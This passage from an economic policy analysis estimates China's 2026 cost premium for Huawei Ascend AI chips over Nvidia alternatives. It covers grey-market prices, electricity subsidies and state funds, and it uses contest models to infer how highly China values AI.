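That commitment will matter more as new factories open. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict American enforcement, the United States has 17 times as much computing power as China in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and 5 times as much if it grows quickly.

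## What domestic chips cost China beyond the alternative

China probably paid between $7 billion and $20 billion more for its 2026 supply of Huawei chips than it would have paid for Nvidia's. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear which Nvidia chips Chinese companies would otherwise have had. Ascend is expensive compared with Nvidia's best current chips, but often good value compared with grey-market prices inside China.

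### The price of arithmetic and of bandwidth

Epoch AI compares the chips at assumed prices of $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. At those prices, each dollar buys 0.34 trillion 4-bit operations per second on the B300 and 0.10 trillion on the 950DT, so arithmetic costs 3.4 times as much on the Huawei chip. Memory bandwidth costs the same on both, with a dollar buying 0.2 gigabytes per second. On these figures, a company that uses its chips mainly for decode pays no premium for the 950DT itself, though it may for electricity and networking.

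The speeds come from the makers' specifications, but the $20,000 price is a guess, and later reports put it both higher and lower. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card by September 2026, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). At that price, arithmetic costs 6.3 times as much as on a B300, and bandwidth, which costs about the same on both at $20,000, costs 1.9 times as much.

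The lower figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), which values DeepSeek's planned purchase of 160,000 chips at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. At that price, the gap in arithmetic per dollar would shrink to 2.7 times. This is weak evidence because it comes from a newsletter's summary of a Taiwanese news story. Still, a customer that orders half a year's supply and helps improve the software could well get a large discount.

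Huawei's other chips are better value. A 950PR sold for about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 80,000 by September, and a 910C rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Dividing each price by the chip's rating in H100-equivalents puts them on the same scale as Nvidia's. (The conversions use September's exchange rate of 6.71 yuan to the dollar.)

| Chip and price | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
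|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, approximate price | $40,000 | $11,700 |
| Ascend 910C, September 2026 | $16,400 | $21,300 |
| Ascend 950PR, September 2026 | $11,900 | $23,600 |
| Nvidia H200, Nvidia's price | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, implied by DeepSeek's order | $16,000 | $31,700 |
| Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI's assumption | $20,000 | $39,600 |
| Nvidia H200, bought by a Chinese university | $65,200 | $65,200 |
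| Ascend 950DT, September 2026 quote | $37,300 | $73,700 |
| Nvidia H200, share of a grey-market server | $111,800 | $111,800 |

The B300's figure counts two 4-bit operations as one 8-bit operation, which favors a chip designed for 4-bit work. The B300's advantage would be smaller for a model that needs 8-bit numbers.

The 950PR costs twice as much per unit of arithmetic as the B300, but less than an H200 at Nvidia's own price. Slow memory keeps its price down, so the savings apply mainly to prefill. Epoch AI considers Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation chip with the same 4-bit speed and bandwidth, a closer match for the 950PR than the B300. The related RTX Pro 5500, which Chinese companies were ordering in huge numbers, costs $11,400, only slightly less than a 950PR. For prefill, the 950PR may therefore cost almost no more than a chip that US rules allow.

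### Which Nvidia chip is the alternative

A Chinese company could not lawfully import a B300 in 2026, but it could rent one abroad until November. The rent had to cover the operator's building, borrowing and profit as well as the chip, so the 3.4-fold gap overstates what the company saved. A company with a licence from Washington and permission from Beijing could instead buy an H200 for about $27,000. Per unit of 8-bit arithmetic, a 950DT costs 1.5 times as much as an H200 at Epoch AI's assumed price, and 2.7 times as much at the price quoted in September.

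Most companies had neither permission nor enough foreign capacity, so their alternative was the grey market. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there, or about 750,000 yuan per chip and 379 yuan for each trillion 8-bit operations per second. A 950DT at 250,000 yuan costs 250 yuan for the same speed, about a third less. The comparison is slightly unfair to the H200, because the server price includes processors, networking and a case that a 950DT buyer would have to pay for separately.

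EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the 6 million yuan was also only an asking price, with no confirmed sale. It also reports that a university bought two H200 cards in October for 437,350 yuan each. That is 221 yuan for each trillion operations per second, 12 per cent cheaper than the Ascend 950DT. Ascend is therefore cheaper than the H200 at the asking price but more expensive at the price the university paid, so we can safely conclude only that it was competitive with what an ordinary Chinese buyer could get. Newer Nvidia chips were no cheaper on this market. If a Blackwell server priced at 20 million yuan holds eight B300s, it costs about $109,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly the same as the H200 server.

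The grey-market price is the right comparison for a company deciding what to buy. But keeping H200s out of China helped raise that price, so the policy's extra cost to the country is better measured against Nvidia's prices outside China, with an allowance for chips that Washington would not have sold.

All these comparisons assume that buyers get the same share of rated speed from each chip. Huawei's largest published training run reached 30 per cent utilisation with a mixture-of-experts model. If an Nvidia cluster reached 40 per cent, each Ascend would do three quarters as much useful work per unit of rated speed, and the 3.4-fold gap would become 4.5-fold. The 950PR would then cost more per unit of useful work than an H200 at Nvidia's price, instead of less.

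### Where the extra money goes

Only part of a high price for an Ascend chip is a loss to China. Some of the money pays for scarce materials or foreign memory, but any profit Huawei makes is a transfer from one Chinese company to another.

Sellers blame the price increases on memory. Reuters' sources said that Chinese chipmakers increasingly rely on grey-market HBM, which typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. The 950DT's price rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, which implies an earlier price of 167,000 to 208,000 yuan and an increase of $6,200 to $12,400 per card. The card has 144 gigabytes of memory, so memory costs would have had to rise by $43 to $86 per gigabyte to explain the whole increase. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates use a total price of $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch calls very conservative. The true price could be several times higher, but it would need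 to be much higher still for Huawei's margin to have stayed the same.

The 950PR is another reason to doubt that HBM explains everything, because its price rose by a third although it probably contains no HBM. Other kinds of memory also became more expensive, but a company with a long queue of customers can charge more even if its costs don't rise. The same Reuters sources said that Cambricon had also raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent. Cambricon responded that it had announced no price increase, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*, but that statement doesn't explicitly deny quoting customers higher prices.

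Buyers pay most of the premium on chips, and Huawei and its memory suppliers share it. Any part that goes to smugglers of Korean memory leaves China.

### Electricity

Electricity adds much less to the cost. A CloudMatrix system draws 559 kilowatts, about 317 more than Nvidia racks with the same computing power would need. Over a year, the extra 2.8 million kilowatt-hours cost about $167,000 at 6 cents each. The system's 384 chips cost about $6.3 million at September's price, so the extra electricity adds 2.6 per cent to that each year, or 13 per cent over five years. Cooling would add somewhat more.

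The power bill depends heavily on location. Industrial electricity can cost as little as 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in the western provinces of Ningxia and Gansu but 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai, according to Fortune (2026). The same 317 kilowatts would cost $139,000 a year at the lower rate and nearly $700,000 at the higher one, which is one reason to build large Ascend systems in the west.

Some local governments in China have taken on part of the cost of running domestic chips. In early November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used them. Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry*, a summary of the report, says that technology companies had complained to regulators about the running costs of Huawei's and Cambricon's chips. The discount would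 lower the electricity price to about 0.4 yuan (roughly 6 cents) per kilowatt-hour. Some provinces also offered cash, in some cases enough to run a data centre for about a year.

The discount is surprisingly generous because it applies to the whole electricity bill, not just the extra power. An operator paying half price to power a CloudMatrix system has a bill only 16 per cent higher than it would for equivalent Nvidia racks at full price. Experts cited in the report estimated that Chinese chips used 30 to 50 per cent more electricity per token than the H20, the chip that Chinese operators had actually been giving up. At half price, the bill would be 25 to 35 per cent lower than for the H20 at full price.

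If 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour is half the normal price, the discount on one CloudMatrix costs a province or its grid company about $290,000 a year. But the electricity may cost China less than the tariff, because some of it would otherwise go unused. Fortune cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030. If all the Ascend chips made in 2026 are as inefficient as CloudMatrix, they will need about 0.9 gigawatts more than Nvidia's GB200 racks would. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) describes the discounts as an attempt to exploit cheap and abundant power, one of China's few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure.

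### Computing power left in Hong Kong

Keeping out H200s may be one of the largest costs of China's drive for domestic chips, though no one is billed for it. The 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong have about two thirds of the computing power of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. That equals 13 per cent of all the computing power the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to have by the end of the year. Matching them would take nearly 1.2 million 950DTs, almost four times as many as Huawei was expected to make in 2026. At September's quote, those would cost $44 billion, compared with about $16 billion for the H200s.

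The number of chips China has given up is uncertain. Nvidia's reported sales suggest it is far fewer than 600,000. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 H200s per company, so the ten approved buyers could have bought a million if they all had the same allowance. Some of the chips held outside the mainland may also be in use rather than still in boxes, since a Chinese company can run an H200 in a Hong Kong data centre.

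The loss is smaller than the chips' full value, because a company that doesn't buy an H200 keeps its $27,000. It loses only the difference between that price and what the chip was worth to it. If the most that buyers would have paid was spread evenly between $27,000 and the $65,200 the university paid, they would have gained an average of about $19,000 per chip, or $11.4 billion for 600,000 chips.

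That estimate is based on one small purchase and a hypothetical range of buyers. If many companies would have paid the $112,000 implied by the server quote, the loss would be more than twice as large. If officials release the chips after a year, the loss would be perhaps a fifth of the total for chips that last five years. If Washington withdrew the licences before then, the loss would be permanent.

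### State funds

The largest sums of public money are also the hardest to count as a cost. China's third national chip fund, Big Fund III, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. The Ministry of Finance holds the biggest stake, alongside state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments. The fund is about as large as the first two combined, which raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and 204.1 billion in 2019, and is close in size to the $53 billion of incentives in the American CHIPS Act.

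The state has kept investing since then. The Big Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder through a record buyout (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). State-owned companies are also setting up chip funds. The insurer China Life planned a $737 million fund as the government called for more patient investment (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*).

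A much bigger addition is possible. Bloomberg's *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025) reported in December that officials were considering a package of subsidies and financing worth 200 billion to 500 billion yuan ($28 billion to $70 billion). Asianet Newsable noted that this would be on top of existing support. The amount and the recipients were still undecided, and the government is not known to have adopted the package since, so it would be wrong to count it as a cost.

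The funds buy shares, which may rise in value. SMIC's factories are nearly full, and the state could make money on its stake. The cost of investing in chips is what the money would have earned elsewhere minus what it earns in chips. If all of Big Fund III earned two percentage points a year less than it could have elsewhere, the cost would be just under $1 billion a year. If the fund spent everything in five years and recovered nothing, the cost would be $9.5 billion a year. The lower figure is closer to how such funds are supposed to work, but some losses are likely. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, expects China to build some AI capacity before it looks profitable (Bajarin (2026), in *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*).

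Much of the money also goes to chips for cars, phones and appliances, which China would want to make even if AI didn't exist. When the state pays for a factory, the maker can sell its chips for less than they cost to produce, so the price of an Ascend may not cover its full cost. This is a reason to treat the premium buyers pay as the minimum extra cost to the country, even though some of it becomes Huawei's profit.

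### An estimate for 2026

The chip premium can be calculated from Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output: 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. These chips would cost $27.9 billion at September's prices, or $18.9 billion at prices from the start of the year, with each 950DT at $20,000. Both totals are plausible for a Chinese AI chip market that Reuters puts at $50 billion. The same rated computing power would cost $10.2 billion in B300s, or $23.5 billion in H200s at Nvidia's price.

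| Cost | If China could have had B300s | If China could have had H200s | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 chips | $8.7 billion to $17.7 billion | between a saving of $4.6 billion and a cost of $4.4 billion | Buyers |
| Extra electricity over five years | $2.4 billion | left out, probably smaller | Data-centre operators and local governments |
| H200s kept out | not counted | $11.4 billion | Companies that wanted them |
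| Total | $11.1 billion to $20.1 billion | $6.8 billion to $15.8 billion | |

The H200s kept out of China count as a cost only when the H200 is the alternative, because a company that could freely get B300s would hardly miss an older chip. The two cases give overlapping totals for different reasons. China overpays for the chips it buys if the alternative is the B300, whereas if the alternative is the H200, it pays a fairly normal price for Ascends but goes without hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that it could have had as well. The H200 case is closer to the choice that officials faced in 2026, since Washington had licensed the H200 and not the B300, though the biggest companies could rent B300s until November.

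The most reliable inputs are the speed ratings, CloudMatrix's power consumption and the university's purchase price. The other Chinese prices come from unnamed sources, and the figure for Huawei's output is an outside estimate. The price and lifetime of the B300, the price of electricity and the value of the missing H200s are assumptions.

The 950DT has the largest effect on the upper figure. It makes up about a fifth of Huawei's estimated output, but at September's price it accounts for $10 billion of the $17.7 billion premium over B300s. Huawei had delivered few 950DTs by early December, so much of that cost will probably come in 2027.

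Poor software, however, raises the premium. If Ascends do only three quarters as much useful work as their ratings suggest, fewer Nvidia chips would be needed to replace them, which adds $2.6 billion to the premium over B300s and nearly $6 billion to that over H200s. Engineers' time adds tens of millions of dollars for each laboratory that moves its training to Ascends, and delays to models may cost more than that. The table also omits other Chinese designers, which produce less than a quarter of domestic computing power. Including them would raise the chip premium by up to a third if their prices are similar. Losses on state investments would add to the total.

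Huawei's chips as a whole cost 1.8 to 2.7 times as much as B300s with the same rated performance. The multiple for the 950DT alone is 3.4, but cheaper chips bring the average down. Allowing for the Huawei chips' poorer utilisation raises the range to 2.5 to 3.6, so 3.4 is a reasonable figure for the laggard's cost disadvantage in the contest models, though towards the high end.

### The premium beside total AI spending

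Total AI investment for 2026 won't be known until companies publish their accounts for the year, but spending by the largest Chinese investors indicates the scale. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, and that Tencent invested 53 billion in the second quarter alone, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. If Tencent kept up that pace for a year, the two companies together would invest about 338 billion yuan, or $50 billion. Not all of that is for AI, but the figure excludes ByteDance, which is private, and state-funded data centres.

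BOFIT cites a Rhodium Group estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did. If that ratio still held in 2026, American companies would invest at least $500 billion, based on Alibaba and Tencent's $50 billion.

A premium of $7 billion to $20 billion is a heavy burden on Chinese AI companies, equal to 14 to 40 per cent of what Alibaba and Tencent invest, but it explains little of the gap with the United States. If Chinese buyers could have spent the whole $27.9 billion on B300s, they would have got about 2.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 870,000. That would still be a tenth of the computing power Nvidia was expected to ship in the same year.

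## What the cost premium says about how China values AI

A buyer who knowingly pays $7 billion to $20 billion extra for a year's supply of slower chips must expect something in return. That premium implies that the buyer values success at anywhere from tens of billions of dollars to trillions. The range is this wide mostly because nobody knows how likely China is to succeed.

### From spending to the prize

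If China chose to pay a premium of $20 billion, it expected at least $20 billion in benefits, since nobody should knowingly spend more on something than it is worth to them. That minimum is not very informative, because $20 billion is only about 0.1 per cent of China's annual economic output.

The minimum value of success is higher if the premium only improves China's odds. If success is worth V and the premium raises its probability by d, the premium is worth paying only if V is at least the premium divided by d. For a $20 billion premium that adds two percentage points, success must be worth at least $1 trillion. The minimum falls to $200 billion if the gain is ten points and rises to $4 trillion if it is half a point. These gains are illustrative, and the calculation should use the gain officials expected when they made the choice. If they were too hopeful about Ascend, they could have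 paid the same premium while valuing success much less.

Keeping H200s out may even set China back in the short run, because it leaves Chinese laboratories with less computing power. The extra spending on domestic chips makes sense only if China gains later from a larger chip industry, or if Nvidia's chips become unavailable.

The lottery contest gives a value for the prize instead of a minimum, but it assumes much more. In that model, the laggard adds effort until vx/(x + y)² = k. Multiplying both sides by its effort, y, gives v × p × (1 − p) = ky, where p is its chance of winning, y/(x + y), and ky is its total spending. The prize is therefore worth spending divided by p(1 − p). The unit cost drops out, which helps because chip prices are so uncertain. In the all-pay auction, the laggard only breaks even on average, so the prize is worth its average spending divided by p.

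Both formulas use China's total spending on the contest, not just the premium. The table assumes an illustrative $100 billion. This is close to the highest estimate of China's 2025 AI capital spending cited in *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, which is $98 billion.

| China's chance of winning | Prize in the lottery contest | Prize in the all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
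| 50% | $400 billion | $200 billion |
| 23% | $565 billion | $435 billion |
| 15% | $784 billion | $667 billion |
| 5% | $2.1 trillion | $2.0 trillion |

The choice of model matters much less than the choice of p. In the lottery contest, p is China's share of total effort, and its share of computing power is one possible guide to that. Rhodium Group's estimate that the United States would have 6 times as much computing power as China in 2027 makes p one seventh and the prize about $820 billion. With the 12-fold American lead that Rhodium Group expects under strict enforcement, p falls to one thirteenth, and the same $100 billion of spending implies a prize of $1.4 trillion. If China still valued the prize at $820 billion, it should cut its spending to $58 billion. Spending that did not fall under strict enforcement would therefore suggest a higher valuation, at least in this model.

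The comparison with the United States doesn't depend on p. Each side spends its own valuation of the prize times p(1 − p), which is the same for both, so the ratio of their spending equals the ratio of their valuations. A laggard can therefore increase its spending and still value winning less than the leader does. Luong cites an estimate of at least $350 billion for the AI capital spending of four American companies in 2025. Estimates for China range from $98 billion down to less than $40 billion for the main cloud providers. On those figures, China values the prize at most 28 per cent as much as the United States does, and perhaps only a ninth as much.

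That conclusion is probably too strong. The formula assumes that each side stops spending when another dollar is no longer worth it, but Chinese companies often stop because they can't get more chips. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese companies also have far less capital. A buyer who has to stop early values the prize more than the formula suggests. But much AI investment would pay for itself through advertising or cloud services even without a race. If that is true of half of the $100 billion, every figure in the table falls by half.

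### Insurance against a cut-off

China may be paying for protection more than for a better chance of winning. Bajarin argues that China wants to keep its AI running even if outside suppliers disappear, and that it accepts weaker chips and higher power use in exchange for control.

Refusing imports makes sense as insurance when the chance of a cut-off, multiplied by the loss that domestic chips would prevent, is greater than the premium. Suppose a cut-off would cost China $200 billion in lost output and delayed work, and a domestic chip industry would prevent all of it. A premium of $20 billion a year is worth paying if the chance of a cut-off is at least 10 per cent a year, or 41 per cent over five years. A premium of $7 billion a year is worth paying if the chance is at least 3.5 per cent a year. But Huawei could replace only part of the missing supply. If its chips prevented a quarter of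 the loss, the break-even chance would rise to 40 per cent a year for the larger premium and 14 per cent for the smaller one.

Recent American decisions suggest that some kind of cut-off is likely in any given year. Between October 2022 and November 2026 the US government closed a legal route to Nvidia's chips five times, but it never closed every route, and it reopened sales of the H20 within months. A Chinese official should expect frequent small losses and consider a total one much less likely. Small losses don't justify a large premium. Avoiding a 70 per cent chance of losing $20 billion is worth at most $14 billion, and only if the protection is perfect.

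American policy has also loosened by accident and under pressure. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to the Senate, describes a gap that opened in May 2025, when the administration stopped enforcing a broad rule on chip exports without formally replacing it. For about a year, Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips. The administration also drafted an Affiliates Rule, which would have extended its trade blacklist to any foreign company at least half owned by a listed one, but shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation. China can therefore lower the chance of a cut-off in ways other than making its own chips.

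A domestic industry might also lower that chance. In a 2026 report on how China obtains AI technology, the House Select Committee on the CCP recommends the SCALE Act, a bill that would tie American export limits to what China can already make at scale. If Congress passed it, a better Ascend would raise the limit on the chips Nvidia could sell to China, so even a government that mainly wanted imports would have a reason to pay for domestic production.

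The main weakness of the insurance argument is that chips keep working after the supplier stops selling them. A buyer who expects a cut-off should get as many H200s as possible beforehand, as Huawei did when it rushed to stockpile Korean memory in December 2024. Leaving 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong protects China only if Washington could disable chips already sold, or if the imports would have held back the domestic industry, which is less likely while Chinese factories are sold out. Insurance explains China's spending on factories and memory plants much better than it explains turning away finished chips during a shortage.

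### A chip industry worth having anyway

China would want a large chip industry even if nobody were racing to build AI. In September 2026 the government published a plan for electronics manufacturing that aims to raise the sector's annual revenue by about half, to 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion), by 2030. According to People's Daily's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), the plan lists chips first under basic industrial strength, and its chip measures range from design software and materials to packaging. An analyst quoted in the article hopes chips will become one of China's main new exports. Chip exports were already worth $201.9 billion in 2025, up 27 per cent from the previous year.

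The commercial return needed to justify the premium is large but not absurd. Assuming chipmakers earn 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, a single year's premium of $20 billion would pay for itself, ignoring interest, if the experience gained added $20 billion a year to sales for ten years. That annual increase equals a tenth of China's chip exports in 2025. Each further year at the same premium would have to add as much again to sales, and learning usually slows as an industry matures.

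Some of the experience already helps more than one company. Chen (2026) reports in the state-run *Global Times* article *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had a new SenseTime model running on their hardware the day it came out. Judging by its name, the model is small, so this is a modest achievement. But a few years of such work would make any Chinese AI chip easier to sell.

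Feith and Chan disagree about what set off the drive. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American export controls, and argues that China wanted self-reliance long before the chip restrictions. Chan agrees that China was already aiming in 2014 to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030, but says two waves of American controls turned that long-standing ambition into a national emergency effort.

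If Chan is right, China is paying much of the premium as insurance after a shock, but if Feith is right, it would pay much of it whatever Washington did. China kept most H200s out after the United States reopened sales, which favours Feith, although one concession after several restrictions may have been too little to restore trust. The effects of the controls are hard to separate from those of the AI boom by date, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the first broad chip restrictions.

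The Communist Party's planners have made chips a priority in their own right. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* notes that the government named semiconductors a "pillar industry" in 2026, alongside aerospace and biotechnology, and promised "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Trivium also found no explicit call in that year's main planning documents for sweeping replacement of foreign products or huge new subsidies, so the private guidance against Nvidia's chips went further than the published plans.

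Fear of sabotage or spying explains some of the refusals. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) gives cybersecurity and protection of the chip industry as reasons for limiting H200 purchases. The fear has some basis, since one of the bills Feith supports would make chipmakers add technical measures to detect when chips are diverted to unauthorized countries. But if officials were worried mainly about hidden access to Chinese data, they would have little reason to let the same companies use the same chips in Hong Kong.

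Domestic politics may also favour refusing Nvidia's chips. An official who lets them in can expect blame if Washington later cuts off sales, but few people will blame an official who keeps them out if an AI model arrives six months late as a result. This would push officials towards domestic chips regardless of how much they cared about AI. It is a plausible guess about how officials behave, but no public evidence shows how much it mattered here.

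Each of these motives explains part of the premium, leaving less to attribute to the AI race. If insurance, exports and security together were worth $15 billion a year to China, only $5 billion of a $20 billion premium would be left for the race. If the premium raises China's chance of winning by two percentage points, the implied prize is then at least $250 billion instead of $1 trillion.

### One race or several

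Xi has described China's goals in AI differently to different audiences. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, that China must "win superiority" in AI. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he wanted China to master high-end chips, to have hardware and software it could control by itself, and to keep the work "strongly oriented toward applications".

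In his July 2026 speech to a foreign audience in Shanghai (Xi 2026, *Full text*), Xi mentioned neither chips nor self-reliance. He called AI a new engine of economic growth and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The earlier speech is better evidence of priorities, because Xi was giving instructions to the people who would carry them out. Still, in both speeches he strongly emphasized using AI throughout the economy.

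Chan takes that emphasis at face value and says that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In his view, China is competing in several AI races at once and cares most about making models cheaper to run, getting people to adopt them, and putting AI into factories, cars and robots. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China adds, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech, that the popularity of China's free models gives it a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

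The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, interprets the record very differently. Its *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top-priority project and treats frontier research and economy-wide adoption as inseparable parts of one strategy. Its evidence includes a Beijing institute founded in 2020 to build general intelligence and a series of local plans and competitions. The Wire China also argues that Chinese laboratories are pursuing the frontier despite the country's focus on deployment, citing the strength of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Feith sees a single contest and thinks computing power will probably decide it.

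Part of this disagreement is about translation. Luong notes that the Chinese term usually translated as AGI refers to broadly capable AI and doesn't imply human-level intelligence. A provincial competition in "general AI" may therefore be about useful factory software. The national five-year plan, in the translation given in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, promises only to "explore pathways" towards AGI, then immediately turns to models for particular industries. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that people at Chinese laboratories also define AGI practically, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and see it as one long-term goal among several.

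A harder problem for Chan's view is that a country short of chips would emphasize efficiency and adoption whatever its priorities. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a preference or an adaptation to necessity, and Chan accepts in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that it is partly necessity. How officials used scarce Nvidia chips is slightly better evidence of their priorities. They reserved the H200s for training, and analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". Officials who cared only about adoption would have had little reason to do that.

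The estimate of the prize also depends on the number of races, because China's chances differ between them. Suppose it spends $80 billion on a race for adoption that it has an even chance of winning, and $20 billion on a race for the most advanced models that it has a 5 per cent chance of winning. The lottery formula gives prizes of $320 billion and about $420 billion, or roughly $740 billion together. Treating the whole $100 billion as spending on the race for the most advanced models gives $2.1 trillion.

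AI could be worth a very large amount to China without being AGI. China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so AI that added 1 per cent to output for five years would be worth $1 trillion. In its five-year plan, the government aims to raise the core digital industries' share of the economy from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030, a bigger change than 1 per cent of output.

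The way China spends on AI chips reveals more about how it values AI than the amount does. Its refusal of most H200s is evidence that Chinese officials don't see a short race to a decisive technology. A government that expected the race to end in two or three years would want as much computing power as possible immediately, so it would let in the H200s and worry later about a memory plant that won't reach full output until 2029. Refusing most of them makes sense only if the government expects AI to matter for a long time and thinks it can accept being behind for part of it.

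That evidence was weaker while Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad, because officials could protect Huawei without giving up much progress in AI. With the American limit on renting, the same policy sacrifices more of that progress. If officials keep the H200s out through 2027 while Chinese labs fall further behind, it will be much harder to believe that they think the next few years are decisive.

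### Officials, companies and who pays

Officials had to steer companies towards domestic chips because most companies wouldn't have paid the premium on their own. This doesn't show that officials value AI more than companies do. Suppose a company loses $10,000 each time it buys an Ascend instead of an Nvidia chip. Its order and bug reports are worth $15,000 to Chinese industry, but only $1,000 of that goes to the company. The company will buy the Nvidia chip, even though China as a whole would gain $5,000 if it bought the Ascend. Its managers could agree with officials about the value of both AI and a Chinese chip industry and still make that choice.

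In the short run, companies seem to want computing power more than officials want them to have it. Companies that apply to buy H200s have to state how many they want and why, according to The Straits Times. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July officials were considering a total of under 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested. Companies had an incentive to exaggerate their requests, but their complaints about shortages have continued. In December Yan Junjie, the founder of the start-up MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026).

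Some company leaders also have grander hopes for AI than those in the government's plans. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, Jamestown Foundation reports. If Wu means it, Alibaba may value the most advanced AI more highly than the officials who limit its chip purchases do. Officials may also disagree among themselves. Feith suggests that some want to force laboratories to rely on Huawei while others are holding out for Blackwell chips. The distinction between state and company is also becoming less clear, since DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society, and investors expect the government to support it.

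Companies pay most of the premium, so it is weak evidence of what the state would pay. An official who orders a company to buy Ascends doesn't have to find the money in a budget. The state's own costs are better evidence. Electricity discounts and poor returns or losses on Big Fund III might together cost it roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, some of it for chips unrelated to AI. If that spending gained two percentage points, it would imply a prize worth at least $50 billion to $500 billion to the state, well below the $1 trillion implied by the full premium.
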